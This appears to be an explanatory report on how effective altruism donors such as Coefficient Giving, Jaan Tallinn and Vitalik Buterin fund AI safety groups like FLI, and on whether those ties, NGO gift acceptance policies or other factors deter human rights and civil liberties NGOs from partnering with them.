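# Effective altruism funding and partnership between AI safety groups and established NGOs

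## The groups, the donors and what would count as a barrier

AI safety groups are nonprofits whose main concern is catastrophe, or loss of human control, from advanced artificial intelligence. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, organised the March 2023 open letter that asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. PauseAI holds street protests for a halt to development, and Encode, which began as a student organisation, lobbies for AI laws. In *The AI Factions*, a guide to American AI politics, Gage (2026) describes the groups' common position as the belief that advanced AI could be catastrophic, so the leading companies need binding rules now. But some groups want development shut down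 altogether, while others put their hopes in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

Established NGOs are human rights, civil liberties, consumer, labour and other progressive organisations that existed before the AI risk debate and have their own members, donors and mandates. Most of their work on AI is against present harms, such as discrimination, surveillance and job losses. Amnesty International campaigns against police use of facial recognition, and the American Civil Liberties Union has gone to court over it. Unions of actors and screenwriters are fighting for consent and payment when companies train models on their members' work.

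The two sides use the same words, which can hide how much they disagree. According to an earlier version of Gage's guide, one camp uses "safety" to mean preventing extinction, while the other uses it to mean preventing bias and discrimination. Two organisations can therefore both demand safe AI but want different laws.

### Effective altruism and longtermism

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. The name dates from 2012, according to Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?*.

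Effective altruists look for problems that are large, solvable and neglected. *Effective altruism in depth*, an introduction on the movement's website, gives the example of insecticide-treated bed nets, which save a child's life for about $5,500. The same criteria led many effective altruists to focus on AI. They argue that human-level AI could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did and that people might lose control of it. Only a few thousand researchers work on keeping such systems aligned with human values, while hundreds of thousands or more work on making them more powerful.

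Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily, or most heavily, in what people do now. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and MacAskill defend a strong form of it. According to Thornley's *Summary* of their paper, they make one claim about value (far-future effects matter most to how good an action is) and one about duty (those effects matter most to what a person should do). Extinction would prevent all later generations from existing, so on this view a small cut in its probability can outweigh a large benefit to people alive today. An NGO that represents people whom an algorithm wrongly denied a job or a benefit has an obvious reason to resist that ranking. But people can fear an AI catastrophe without being longtermists, because it could come within their lifetimes.

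Effective altruism is also distinct from AI safety. Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that global health and development has for years received much more of the movement's money than AI has (eNCA, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026).

### The donors

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the donor that comes up most often. It advises Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. When announcing its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had supported AI safety since 2015 and claimed to have "jumpstarted" the field. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped start FLI and has funded many other groups. Elon Musk was an early donor to FLI, and Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, donated later. The FTX Future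 Fund, the grantmaking arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's crypto exchange, made grants for less than a year before the exchange failed in November 2022. More recently, Anthropic and some of its staff have put money into political campaigns for AI regulation.

These donors differ in their politics and their ties to effective altruism. An NGO's dislike of effective altruism is no reason to refuse money from Musk, though it may have several other reasons to do so. Not all of the donors are political opponents of progressive NGOs. Moskovitz and Tuna have given heavily to Democratic campaigns, and Forlini cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of effective altruists placed themselves on the left.

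### Four steps of partnership

Partnership here means any of four steps, each a greater commitment than the one before:

1. signing the same statement;
2. joining a coalition;
3. running a joint campaign;
4. taking a partner's money.

An NGO that signs a joint statement commits itself only to the text. Its staff can read the whole text beforehand, the work ends on the day of publication, and the director can truthfully tell critics that the organisation has no other connection to the other signatories. An NGO that joins a coalition has meetings to attend, and other people draft statements in its name. A joint campaign takes staff time and exposes each partner to blame for the other's mistakes.

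A grant goes further, because it may pay somebody's salary for a year or more and it leaves a record that a journalist or an opponent can find long afterwards. It also falls under the NGO's gift acceptance policy, the written rules on whose money it will take and on what conditions. The board has to think about what happens if the donor leaves, which gives the donor some influence even if nobody mentions it.

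A scan of research on coalitions by the Public Welfare Foundation (2025), an American grantmaker, also found that loose affiliations may need less ideological agreement than coalitions whose members deal with each other often. It is therefore hard to infer from a shared signature that an NGO has no worries about a partner's donors, or from a refused grant that the NGO would refuse to sign.

### How money could deter

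The claim being tested is that ties to these donors deter established NGOs from working with AI safety groups on AI risk. This is true of a particular NGO only if it turned down a proposal that it would have accepted from the same group with different funders. Donor ties could deter an NGO in five ways.

The clearest barrier is a funding rule. If an NGO's gift acceptance policy excludes, say, technology companies and their founders, the NGO will turn down a gift from them without discussing its merits. But such a rule applies to the gifts an NGO accepts, and normally doesn't stop it from signing a joint letter.

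Fear of reputational damage is a barrier at every public step of a partnership. Reputational spillover is damage that spreads from a disgraced person or organisation to others linked with them, and the obvious source here is the fraud at FTX. The fraud was still in the news in 2026, when Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* was illustrated with a photograph of Caroline Ellison, the convicted former head of Bankman-Fried's trading firm, whom the EA fundraising body Manifund had recently hired.

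An NGO may also distrust the donor's agenda, even if the donor has done nothing disgraceful. It may suspect that rich people have decided which dangers deserve attention, and that the groups they fund will stick to that choice whatever their partners say. Jacobin, a socialist magazine, makes a similar complaint that effective altruists' money increasingly goes to other effective altruists.

An NGO with no objection of its own may still expect opponents to use the tie against it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has spoken of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", as eNCA reported. The Dossier's partisan *Astroturf and EA Dollars* attacked conservatives who had joined an AI coalition with EA funding. It is unclear how much this would frighten a progressive NGO, since abuse from the Trump administration may do it no harm with its own members. In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*,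 the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) doubts that groups often refuse money because of whom else the donor supports, though he allows a possible exception for donors as famously partisan as George Soros or Charles Koch. Effective altruism was nowhere near that well known in 2022, but it may be closer after the attacks of autumn 2026.

The last is conflict of interest. Some of the money behind AI safety comes, or will come, from shares in AI companies, so donors stand to gain from the industry their grantees want to restrain. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, tied the next wave of giving to two stock market listings. Williams (2026) states the objection in the title of an essay, *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*. Unlike the fear of scandal, this conflict remains even when everyone behaves well.

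### Explanations that do not involve money

An NGO may disagree with AI safety groups about which harms matter. Critics of AI safety often argue that attention to unlikely but enormous future risks draws talent, funding and public concern away from people whom AI is already hurting. Roytburg and Miller (2025) call this the distraction argument in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) sets out a milder version. The organisation, a European NGO that studies automated decision-making, takes long-term risks seriously but rejects artificial general intelligence as the sole focus. It also finds gaps in longtermism and effective altruism when people apply them to the social and political effects of AI, and this objection to the ideas would remain even if the donor changed.

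The AI safety and AI ethics camps disagree, and they also have little contact with each other. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of co-author links joined people from the same camp. About 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the camps. The study covers researchers, so its figures apply only loosely to campaigners. Still, *Social movement coalitions* (Van Dyke and Amos, 2017) puts social ties first among five factors critical to forming a coalition, and people who have never worked together have few such ties.

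A narrow mandate can also keep an NGO away. *Interest groups' decisions to join alliances or work alone* (Hojnacki, 1997) combined a statistical model with interviews. Hojnacki found that when a group's interest in an issue was narrow and its potential allies had little to offer, the drawbacks of joining were likely to outweigh the benefits. Groups had more to gain when they stood for a cause, when other groups they thought pivotal had already joined, or when they faced strong organised opposition. Human rights NGOs stand for causes, and the AI industry now spends heavily on elections, so by Hojnacki's account the case for joining should have grown stronger by 2026.

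Finally, the AI safety groups may be the reluctant ones. Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* argued in September 2025 that a popular movement would expose reasonable organisations to association with "perceived crackpot protesters". In that case, reputational damage would spread to AI safety groups rather than from them. Lovely was answering a related worry, that money for partisan groups would turn the other party against AI safety. An AI safety group that needs Republican votes may therefore never ask an established NGO to work with it.

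General research on coalitions gives no particular reason to expect a partner's funding source to be a barrier. Public Welfare Foundation's *Coalition Conditions for Success* (2025) lists ten conditions, including shared goals, governance, available resources and power sharing. The source of a partner's money is not on the list, although a general list could easily miss a problem specific to one field.

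### One refusal, several causes

In a hypothetical case, a civil liberties organisation with thirty staff works mainly on facial recognition. An AI safety group whose largest donor is Coefficient Giving invites it to join a coalition supporting a bill that would require developers to test their models for catastrophic risks. The group also offers a grant to pay for one post. The director replies that the organisation lacks the capacity at present.

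The same reply could have any of several explanations. The board may have a rule against money from technology fortunes, which the director found awkward to mention. The press officer may have remembered FTX. The policy staff may think the bill is a distraction from facial recognition, or they may like it but have no mandate to work on it. The AI safety group may have sent its invitation a week before the deadline because its lobbyist did not want a left-wing name on the letterhead. It may also be true that thirty people are too few.

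Changing the offer would show why the organisation declined. If it joined once the grant was removed, the rule was the obstacle. If it joined when a trade union paid for the coalition, the obstacle was the donor. If it joined only after the sponsors added a clause on facial recognition, money had little to do with its refusal. In practice, nobody can repeat the invitation on different terms, so the evidence has to come from patterns across many NGOs over several years.

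### Four predictions

If funding is the barrier, four things should follow.

1. **NGOs should refuse the same donors on other issues.** An objection to Moskovitz's fortune ought to apply to a grant for prison reform as much as to one for AI policy. This can be checked, because Open Philanthropy funded criminal justice reform for years. InfluenceWatch, a hostile and partisan source, lists Color of Change, a racial justice organisation, among the recipients up to October 2020. Acceptance at that date counts against a standing objection to the donor. It cannot show how the same NGOs felt after FTX, or whether they would mind the money more where the donor has a stake in AI.

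2. **NGOs should pull back after November 2022.** This tests the fear of spillover more than anything else, since a funding rule or a conflict of interest would not change on the day a crypto exchange failed. The date is an unlucky one for the purpose. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month, and interest in AI rose everywhere. Joint work could have grown after the collapse and still have grown less than it would have done otherwise. The more telling cases are NGOs that already had ties to AI safety groups or their donors and then dropped them.

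3. **NGOs should give money as their reason.** Silence is weak evidence here, because organisations seldom explain a refusal in public and have every motive to be polite. An explicit statement is worth more, but money can also be the convenient reason, easier to defend to members than a dispute about the probability of extinction. The best evidence would be an NGO that praised a proposal and declined it because of who was paying.

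4. **NGOs should work more readily with AI safety groups that lack these donors.** Guardrails Alliance looks like a natural comparison. Gage reports that it draws on two teachers' unions, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors, as well as on AI industry employees. The last item spoils the comparison somewhat, and so does the group's message. One of its senior advisers, writing as themayadecline (2026), in *I was Zohran's campaign manager*, presents AI safety as a fight against corporate power, which is language that unions already use. If they prefer Guardrails Alliance to FLI, the reason could be the donors or the argument. A clean test needs two groups with the same demands and different money. Evidence from the other side is easier to find: The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported labour unions among the signatories of a declaration that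 FLI was promoting, although the new allies did not necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears.

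## Where AI safety groups' money comes from and what it pays for

AI safety began with a handful of donors and has never had many large ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 under another name, was one of the first organisations to work on the risk of human extinction from AI. The investor Peter Thiel was its lead donor. Campos and Schiff recount in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that Yudkowsky introduced Thiel to the founders of DeepMind, the first company that set out to build artificial general intelligence, and that Thiel became DeepMind's first investor.

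Three other fortunes, those of Moskovitz and Tuna, Tallinn and Buterin, have since supplied much of the field's money.

### Moskovitz, Tuna and Tallinn

Open Philanthropy gave FLI a first grant in 2015 and renewed it in each of the next three years. The EA Forum's entry on FLI puts Open Philanthropy's total at $1.9 million. According to an analysis cited in Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, Open Philanthropy had spent about $336 million on AI safety by 2024, roughly 12% of the $2.8 billion it had given to all causes since 2017. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving announced $1 billion for GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities. That is about three times its total AI safety spending up to 2024.

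Open Philanthropy's staff investigated and recommended grants, and Good Ventures or another donor paid for them, so the money did not always come from Moskovitz and Tuna. Late in 2024 a member of its AI governance staff wrote that Open Philanthropy regularly advised more than twenty other philanthropists on catastrophic risks, and that over the previous year it had helped move tens of millions of dollars of other donors' money to groups in that field. A critic within effective altruism replied that Good Ventures still supplied at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. The staff member denied this, especially for AI governance. An NGO with rules about whose money it takes would need to know who is right, since the organisation that announces a grant may not be the one that pays for it.

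Tallinn gives much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which publishes its grants after each round. In 2024 the fund distributed about $21.1 million, roughly $15 million of it for AI work, and Tallinn paid for all but two of the grants. The Center for AI Safety received $1.1 million and its sister organisation for political advocacy received $1.6 million. The fund's main panel recommended $11.8 million in grants, a panel concerned with freedom recommended $3.4 million, and a panel concerned with fairness recommended $2.5 million, about an eighth of the fund's total. The fairness panel is the closest thing in AI safety philanthropy to a budget for the concerns of established NGOs.

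### The Future of Life Institute's accounts

FLI publishes enough financial information to trace its funding year by year. Musk was its first big donor, pledging $10 million in January 2015. According to FLI's *Finances* page, this seed funding paid for the world's first academic grant programme in AI safety. Tallinn, who still sits on FLI's board, has also donated, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund has given $500,000.

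Buterin's gift was far larger than any of these. In 2021 he gave FLI cryptocurrency worth $665.8 million, according to InfluenceWatch. Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position* show that FLI's net assets fell from $537.1 million at the start of 2022 to $11.6 million at the end. Most of the drop came from $372.7 million in grants to other charitable organisations. FLI also lost $150.8 million on its investments and received only $21,898 in new donations that year.

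The table's figures for 2023 and 2024 come from the Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements*, and those for 2025 come from its *Financial Statements*.

| Year | Contributions received | Largest part of them | Share of contributions | Grants FLI paid | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $21,898 | small gifts | n/a | $372.7m | $379.0m |
| 2023 | $4.87m | donated investments, $4.25m | 87% | $9.2m | $16.3m |
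| 2024 | $21.14m | donated investments, $21.05m | 99.6% | $7.3m | $17.4m |
| 2025 | $45.23m | Lightcone Foundation, $45.20m | 99.9% | $26.7m | $46.2m |

In 2025, donors other than the Lightcone Foundation gave FLI a total of $36,821. FLI's website mentions more than 1,800 donations "from a wide range of donors", which is an accurate count since 2014 but a poor guide to who funds FLI.

Lightcone is closely tied to FLI. FLI's executive director sits on Lightcone's board, and Kindora, a website that compiles foundations' tax filings, lists FLI's president, Max Tegmark, as Lightcone's leader. Kindora also lists a grant of $21,050,000 from Lightcone to FLI, which exactly matches the investments that FLI received in 2024.

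Lightcone's money probably came from Buterin. FLI says that part of his 2021 gift serves as an endowment, and that funds of this kind covered the gap between its income and its spending in 2025. But FLI itself had total assets of only $5.7 million at the end of that year, and its accounts show that the donation from Lightcone closed the gap. The simplest explanation is that FLI moved most of the gift to related organisations in 2022 and now draws on it through donations from one of them.

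This also explains why FLI has published two very different figures for its income. According to InfluenceWatch, it publicly reported $624,714 for 2023, $600,000 of it from one person. Its accounts show $4,874,714, and the difference is the $4.25 million of donated investments. For 2024, an earlier version of Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page listed $85,000 from individual and new donors, while the accounts show $21.1 million. Leaving out the transfers is defensible if they are FLI's own endowment being returned to it. But an NGO's compliance officer who found both figures without an explanation would have reason to ask about them.

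FLI is mostly a crypto-funded organisation. Open Philanthropy has only ever given it a small fraction of what Buterin gave. Musk's donations are old and make up a small part of the total, and Lightcone supplied almost all of FLI's income in 2024 and 2025. FLI now refuses donations from AI companies, including Musk's SpaceXAI. An NGO that avoided FLI because of effective altruism's main donor would be mistaken about where FLI's money comes from.

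FLI says Buterin has no formal or informal role in its decisions. This is easier to believe because he has already handed over the money without conditions, so he cannot threaten to withhold the next instalment. *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), FLI's entry in the German Bundestag's lobby register, also describes Lightcone's 2025 gift as unrestricted. Most AI safety groups have no such reserve and have to apply for funding again every year or two.

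### Adding up the whole field

The best-known attempt to total this funding comes from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes about technology culture and has long criticised what she calls AI doom. Fortune (2025) reported her estimate that a small circle of donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried, had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI. She had documented hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a moratorium. In October 2026 she published a larger map, in which she counted about $2.88 billion and attributed about 71% of it to Coefficient Giving.

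On that map, Coefficient Giving's share is about $2 billion, six times the $336 million in the tally that ended in 2024. Two years of growth may explain part of the gap. The method explains another part, because the map combines past grants with projections of future giving, which nobody has received, and with transfers between organisations, which can count one gift several times. FLI's accounts, for example, show that Buterin gave $665.8 million, FLI then granted out $372.7 million, and Lightcone sent back $21 million in 2024 and $45 million in 2025. Adding these amounts gives $1.1 billion, although the original gift was less than $700 million.

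Weiss-Blatt's hostility is a reason to check which groups she includes, but not to doubt that the grants exist, since Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund publish theirs. Her broader point about concentration also holds despite the problems with her total. Open Philanthropy's own leaders acknowledged in 2024 that relying so heavily on one funder was a structural risk, especially for work on catastrophic risks. An NGO that refused every partner with a grant from Coefficient Giving would rule out much of the field, though not FLI on the basis of its current budget.

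### Research, training and policy staff

Most of the money has paid for people who study AI. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists 37 grants that Open Philanthropy made from 2015 to 2020 at least partly for their effect on AI governance. The recipients were mainly universities and think tanks, such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for a New American Security and a new centre at Georgetown University. One grant, in 2016, went to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group and the only recipient that resembles the established NGOs that now campaign on AI.

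Open Philanthropy had a reason for this pattern. It was unsure whether many policies would make a catastrophe less likely or more likely. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the danger, for instance, or it might give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. Open Philanthropy called this problem sign uncertainty and illustrated it with two imaginary grants of $1 million. One has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise achieves nothing, so its expected value is:

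0.4 × 100 = 40 units.

The other has the same 40% chance of 100 units of benefit, but also a 20% chance of 100 units of harm:

0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 units.

The possible harm halves the grant's value, even though the grant is twice as likely to help as to hurt. A study of a proposed law will usually be useless at worst, while a campaign for the law can do damage if the law turns out to be bad. A donor who reasons this way will fund the study first. Established NGOs mostly want partners for campaigns, so this reasoning led donors to direct money elsewhere, even if they had nothing against the NGOs.

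By late 2024 attitudes had changed more than spending. The staff member who described Open Philanthropy's network of donors also wrote that frontier AI companies were creating enormous risks and needed substantial regulatory guardrails. But most of the AI funding had still gone to developing talent and producing basic knowledge. The AI teams spent almost no time advocating particular policies, preferring to support many groups that disagreed with one another. In 2025 Open Philanthropy's grants included $4.1 million for Epoch AI, which measures trends in AI, $775,000 for a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, and $442,000 for the Centre for the Governance of AI to bring people into the field.

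Tallinn's funding followed a similar pattern in 2024. MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, received $639,000. Encode, then called Encode Justice, received $50,000, and the Midas Project, a small watchdog that monitors AI companies, received $31,000. Encode and the Midas Project work in public and need allies, and together they received about an eighth as much as MATS.

### Campaigns and grassroots groups

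Vael Gates, who founded the grassroots group Humans in Control, helped compile a survey of groups that organise the public against AI risk. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) argues that such groups have been "very underfunded" compared with the rest of AI safety. The shortage affects both ordinary charities and the American nonprofits that are freer to lobby. Gates adds that groups used to having little money can stop attempting the ambitious projects that would justify more. Grassroots work also takes time to show results after a grant arrives.

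Gates has worked in this area full-time and may be inclined to think it deserves more. Most of the groups wrote their own survey entries, and nobody checked them independently. But the complaint is consistent with what the donors have published about themselves. Campos and Schiff, who are outside grassroots campaigning, reach a related conclusion. They describe AI safety as an elite-led project with close ties to major donors. They contrast it with the climate and animal welfare movements, which presented their causes early on as social problems, while AI safety presented its cause as a technical one. Technical problems require laboratories and fellowships, and it is hard to see where a tenants' union or a disability charity would fit in.

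Some of the newer money has gone to reaching the public through the media. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reported that a Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the AI safety movement would fund coverage of artificial intelligence. The $10 million is about two thirds of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to all AI work in 2024. FLI's spending on marketing and communications rose from $961,000 in 2023 to $1.9 million in 2024 and $5.8 million in 2025. Advertising can make an issue popular and may make NGOs more willing to take it up, but it does not pay for anyone to meet with them.

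FLI has come closest to funding that work directly. Its multistakeholder engagement programme, with applications due in February 2025, offered grants to organisations to educate and involve particular groups in society as well as the general public. A professional association or a religious charity could therefore apply for money to talk to its own people about AI without becoming an AI safety group. The programme fell in the year FLI's grants to charitable organisations rose from $7.3 million to $26.7 million. The accounts list all those grants on one line, so it is unclear how much of the increase went to outside constituencies and how much to research, which FLI has always funded.

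In public campaigning on AI safety, money is short mainly among the small groups that recruit volunteers and build local alliances. FLI, which also campaigns publicly, now has a larger budget than many established NGOs.

### How the grantmakers choose

In 2024 Good Ventures decided to leave a handful of smaller causes, which made up less than 5% of its annual grants, and by default to enter no new ones in the near term. Some of the affected work was in AI safety. Moskovitz discussed the decision at length with disappointed grantees, explaining that every cause took some of his energy as well as his money, and that he found the energy harder to give where he lacked conviction. By October 2025 Good Ventures had reopened some of the areas. The cuts were small in dollars, but they showed grantees how much their funding depended on one couple's preferences. An established NGO considering a long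 campaign with one of these groups might reasonably ask whether the group will still exist in three years. Chen, himself a grantmaker, suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes are heavily exposed to AI shares, so a crash could suddenly shrink the field's income.

Good Ventures had also told Open Philanthropy that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI advocacy. Open Philanthropy's staff passed such proposals to other donors. They thought conservative audiences were especially neglected, because most people in AI policy were personally left of centre. This weakens the theory that the main donor's preferences kept progressive NGOs away, since those preferences were an obstacle to conservative partners, and the obstacle for progressive NGOs was the staff's belief that the left already had enough representation.

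In 2025, the former head of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that had relied on these donors, made the fullest complaint about the grantmakers themselves. He estimated that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and argued that the ratio should be reversed. He also examined the careers of the grantmaking staff at five institutions, including Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He found a few who had worked for ordinary charities, but nobody who had made grants at a traditional foundation.

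In an earlier job he had helped run competitions for public grants to homelessness services. Applicants could read the scoring rules beforehand. A housing programme, for example, could earn up to eight points for supplying as many apartments as it had promised. He complained that AI safety donors mostly relied on the informal judgement of people who had spent their careers in effective altruism. He had his own disappointments with these donors. It is also easier to design a scoring sheet for apartments than for preventing a catastrophe that may never happen. But he sent the five institutions a draft and reported that none of their corrections changed his main point.

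Informal judgement favours applicants whom the judges already know. A researcher who has spent two years at an AI safety fellowship will know which questions interest the grantmakers and will probably have met one of them, while a fundraiser at a human rights organisation will have neither advantage. Open Philanthropy published open calls for AI governance proposals, but applicants new to the field would still have had to guess what made a good proposal. Money could therefore go elsewhere without any rule excluding NGOs or any donor objecting to them.

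### The foundations behind the NGOs

Established NGOs get most of their money for AI work from a different group of foundations. The largest pledge so far is $500 million over five years for Humanity AI, which ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar Network, announced in October 2025. Like these foundations, the Open Society Foundations, which George Soros founded, fund human rights and democracy work.

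In Europe, foundations pool some of their money in the European AI & Society Fund. Since 2020, the fund has awarded €13.6 million from 20 foundations to organisations in 27 countries, according to its *About Us* page. FLI gave away considerably more in 2025 alone. The fund's fundraising has sped up, and *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* reports that it raised €10 million over 18 months. Its donors include the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation and the Omidyar Group's AI Collaborative.

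The fund aims to take back the direction of AI from "a few powerful corporations". Its grantees work on present harms, such as discrimination and biometric surveillance. Civio, a Spanish organisation, used the fund's support to take a case about algorithmic transparency to the Supreme Court, and won. The European Disability Forum hired a full-time AI policy officer. The forum had previously depended on digital rights organisations for guidance, and its director says it now makes its own contributions to the AI policy community.

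Before the grant, nobody at the forum would have had the time or knowledge to reply properly if an AI safety group had invited it to join a coalition. With an AI officer in place, joining takes the forum much less effort. But the officer's salary comes from a fund focused on people's rights now, so a proposal about losing control of AI has to compete with the work the officer was hired to do.

Old and new technology fortunes fund both AI safety groups and established NGOs. William Hewlett co-founded Hewlett-Packard, and Pierre Omidyar founded eBay. An NGO whose AI work depends on their foundations can hardly object to technology wealth as such. It may still have narrower objections, to money that comes with a theory about human extinction or to a donor with a stake in today's AI companies.

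AI safety donors and other philanthropists sometimes fund the same groups. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, had a budget of about €2 million in 2023. Its LobbyFacts page lists €365,000 from FLI and €155,000 from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, whose founder made his money in technology publishing. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants included money for JUSTICE, a British law reform and human rights charity, and Foxglove, a British group that takes technology companies and governments to court. Including the Electronic Frontier Foundation in 2016, AI safety donors have funded at least three rights organisations. The sums were small. Foxglove received $30,000, which might cover part of one lawyer's salary.

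### Whether anybody paid for partnership

For most of the period up to 2024, joint work between AI safety groups and established NGOs had no obvious funder. AI safety donors paid for research and training, while the NGOs' foundations paid for work on present harms. A joint campaign on AI risk would not have fit well with either, and even a willing NGO would have had to move staff from work that already had a grant. On this account, donors deterred partnerships mainly by not funding them.

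This explanation has problems. FLI had more than half a billion dollars at the start of 2022 and could have paid for almost any coalition it wanted. If partnerships with NGOs remained rare while FLI was that rich, the cause was a lack of interest or contacts, and money mattered at most indirectly. A shortage of money also doesn't explain a refusal to sign a letter, though it is more relevant to coalitions and joint campaigns.

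Funding meant to make a partnership easier can also complicate it, because an NGO whose costs are covered by FLI or Coefficient Giving has to apply its gift acceptance policy. An Open Philanthropy staff member acknowledged a similar difficulty in 2024, writing that some organisations might prefer funders without its past or present connections to particular grantees and AI companies, and that it was more appropriate for local donors to support some policy groups outside the United States. The staff member was discussing grants in general and did not name any NGO that had refused one.

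Withdrawing funding can do harm. In 2025 an organiser in the AI safety movement urged its donors to support data rights groups, workers' organisations and others already fighting AI companies. He reported that leaders of such groups were suspicious of people who took large sums from technology billionaires. He also described a fund that had abruptly cancelled a grant it had already committed, for unexplained political reasons, after which the recipient cut ties with the movement. He named neither the fund nor the recipient, so readers cannot check the story. If it is accurate, the problem was mainly how the donor behaved, not where the money came from.

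In 2025, FLI more than tripled its grants and started to fund engagement with outside groups, which allows a rough test of whether lack of money was the main obstacle to partnerships. If it was, partnerships should have become more common from then on. If NGOs were put off by who the donors were, the spending should have achieved little or even made them more wary. Interest in AI was rising anyway, so an increase in joint work would not prove that money had been the main obstacle, but the lack of an increase would be strong evidence against it.

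A foundation the NGOs already know could avoid the difficulty by paying for a coalition's staff. The NGOs would then take money only from that foundation, and the AI safety groups would cover their own costs. The McGovern Foundation and FLI are both donors to The Future Society, which suggests that at least one such foundation would be willing to appear alongside FLI.

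## What NGO funding rules forbid and whose money NGOs have taken

Written funding rules are the easiest of the possible barriers to check, because many NGOs publish them. Eight organisations that work on technology and rights publish enough to show whose money they refuse: Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Public Citizen, Access Now, EDRi and AlgorithmWatch. Most of them refuse government money, and several restrict corporate money. None refuses a private foundation's money just because a technology billionaire set the foundation up, and their published rules do not stop them from signing a letter alongside a group that depends on such a foundation's grants.

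### How a gift acceptance policy works

The Civil Liberties Union for Europe's *Model Ethical Funding Policy* (2019) is a template that lawyers drew up with several European rights organisations. It sets separate conditions for money from governments, foundations, companies, religious bodies and individuals. A committee reviews any gift of €50,000 or more, and the board must approve anything above €100,000. Staff can accept gifts under €50,000 without the committee, but the same conditions apply.

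The template's conditions for foundations would usually apply to an AI safety donor. The NGO must check that the foundation's money has a legitimate and transparent source, and that its philosophy or programme does not conflict with the NGO's mission. It also reviews the foundation's past grants to make sure it has no reason to avoid association with the recipients. An NGO considering money from Coefficient Giving would therefore have to decide whether it objects to being associated with Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI. An NGO that regards extinction risk as a distraction from present harms could refuse the money under these conditions, even without a rule about technology wealth. However, the template contains much optional wording, and its existence does not show that any NGO applies it.

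NGOs' funding bans mostly concern governments and companies. Human Rights Watch's *Financials* page rules out government money, even when it comes through a foundation or an official's relative. ACLU's *Financial Info* page also rules out government funding. Public Citizen, the consumer group that Ralph Nader founded, takes neither government nor corporate money. Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, refuses money from the United States government because of the possible risk to the people it supports, according to its *Our Funding, Transparency, and a Pathway to Sustainability*. The bans are fairly easy to explain, since these NGOs investigate, sue or lobby governments and companies.

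Amnesty International has the most detailed published procedure for checking donors it has not banned. Its *Global Fundraising Policy* (2016) allows gifts from foundations and companies if the gifts help its human rights work without compromising its independence or credibility. Its *Global Fundraising Guidelines* (2018) describe the checks.

Suppose FLI offers one of Amnesty's national branches €60,000 to hire somebody to work on AI. The branch has to screen any foundation that gives it more than €10,000 in a year. Staff first search the web for the donor's name alongside terms such as "human rights" and "criticism", looking for links to abuses or for values and goals incompatible with Amnesty's mission. If they find a possible problem, they work through a longer list of concerns. The list covers direct harm, such as exploiting workers or supplying surveillance technology to the police,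 and risks to Amnesty's reputation, including financial misconduct, criminal activity and strong links to people or companies that have contributed to abuses. Colleagues then review the results. The branch's director can approve a grant of up to €400,000, and the secretary general decides on anything larger.

Staff would find plenty of criticism of FLI's donors, but the list doesn't include technology wealth, cryptocurrency or longtermism. Thiel, an early donor to MIRI, would be harder to clear because he co-founded Palantir, which sells data analysis software to police and immigration authorities.

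The purpose of FLI's grant could cause more difficulty than its source. Amnesty refuses gifts with restrictions that might skew its core programme, and a post reserved for extinction risk might well do that. FLI could avoid the problem by offering the same sum for work on facial recognition.

Amnesty's trustees must also set aside political and ethical views that have no direct bearing on its interests, and they cannot treat ethics and values as decisive on their own. A trustee who thinks longtermism is nonsense would therefore need a further reason to refuse a longtermist's donation. But attitudes within a particular group of stakeholders can justify rejecting a donor who passes every formal test, so objections from enough members could be sufficient.

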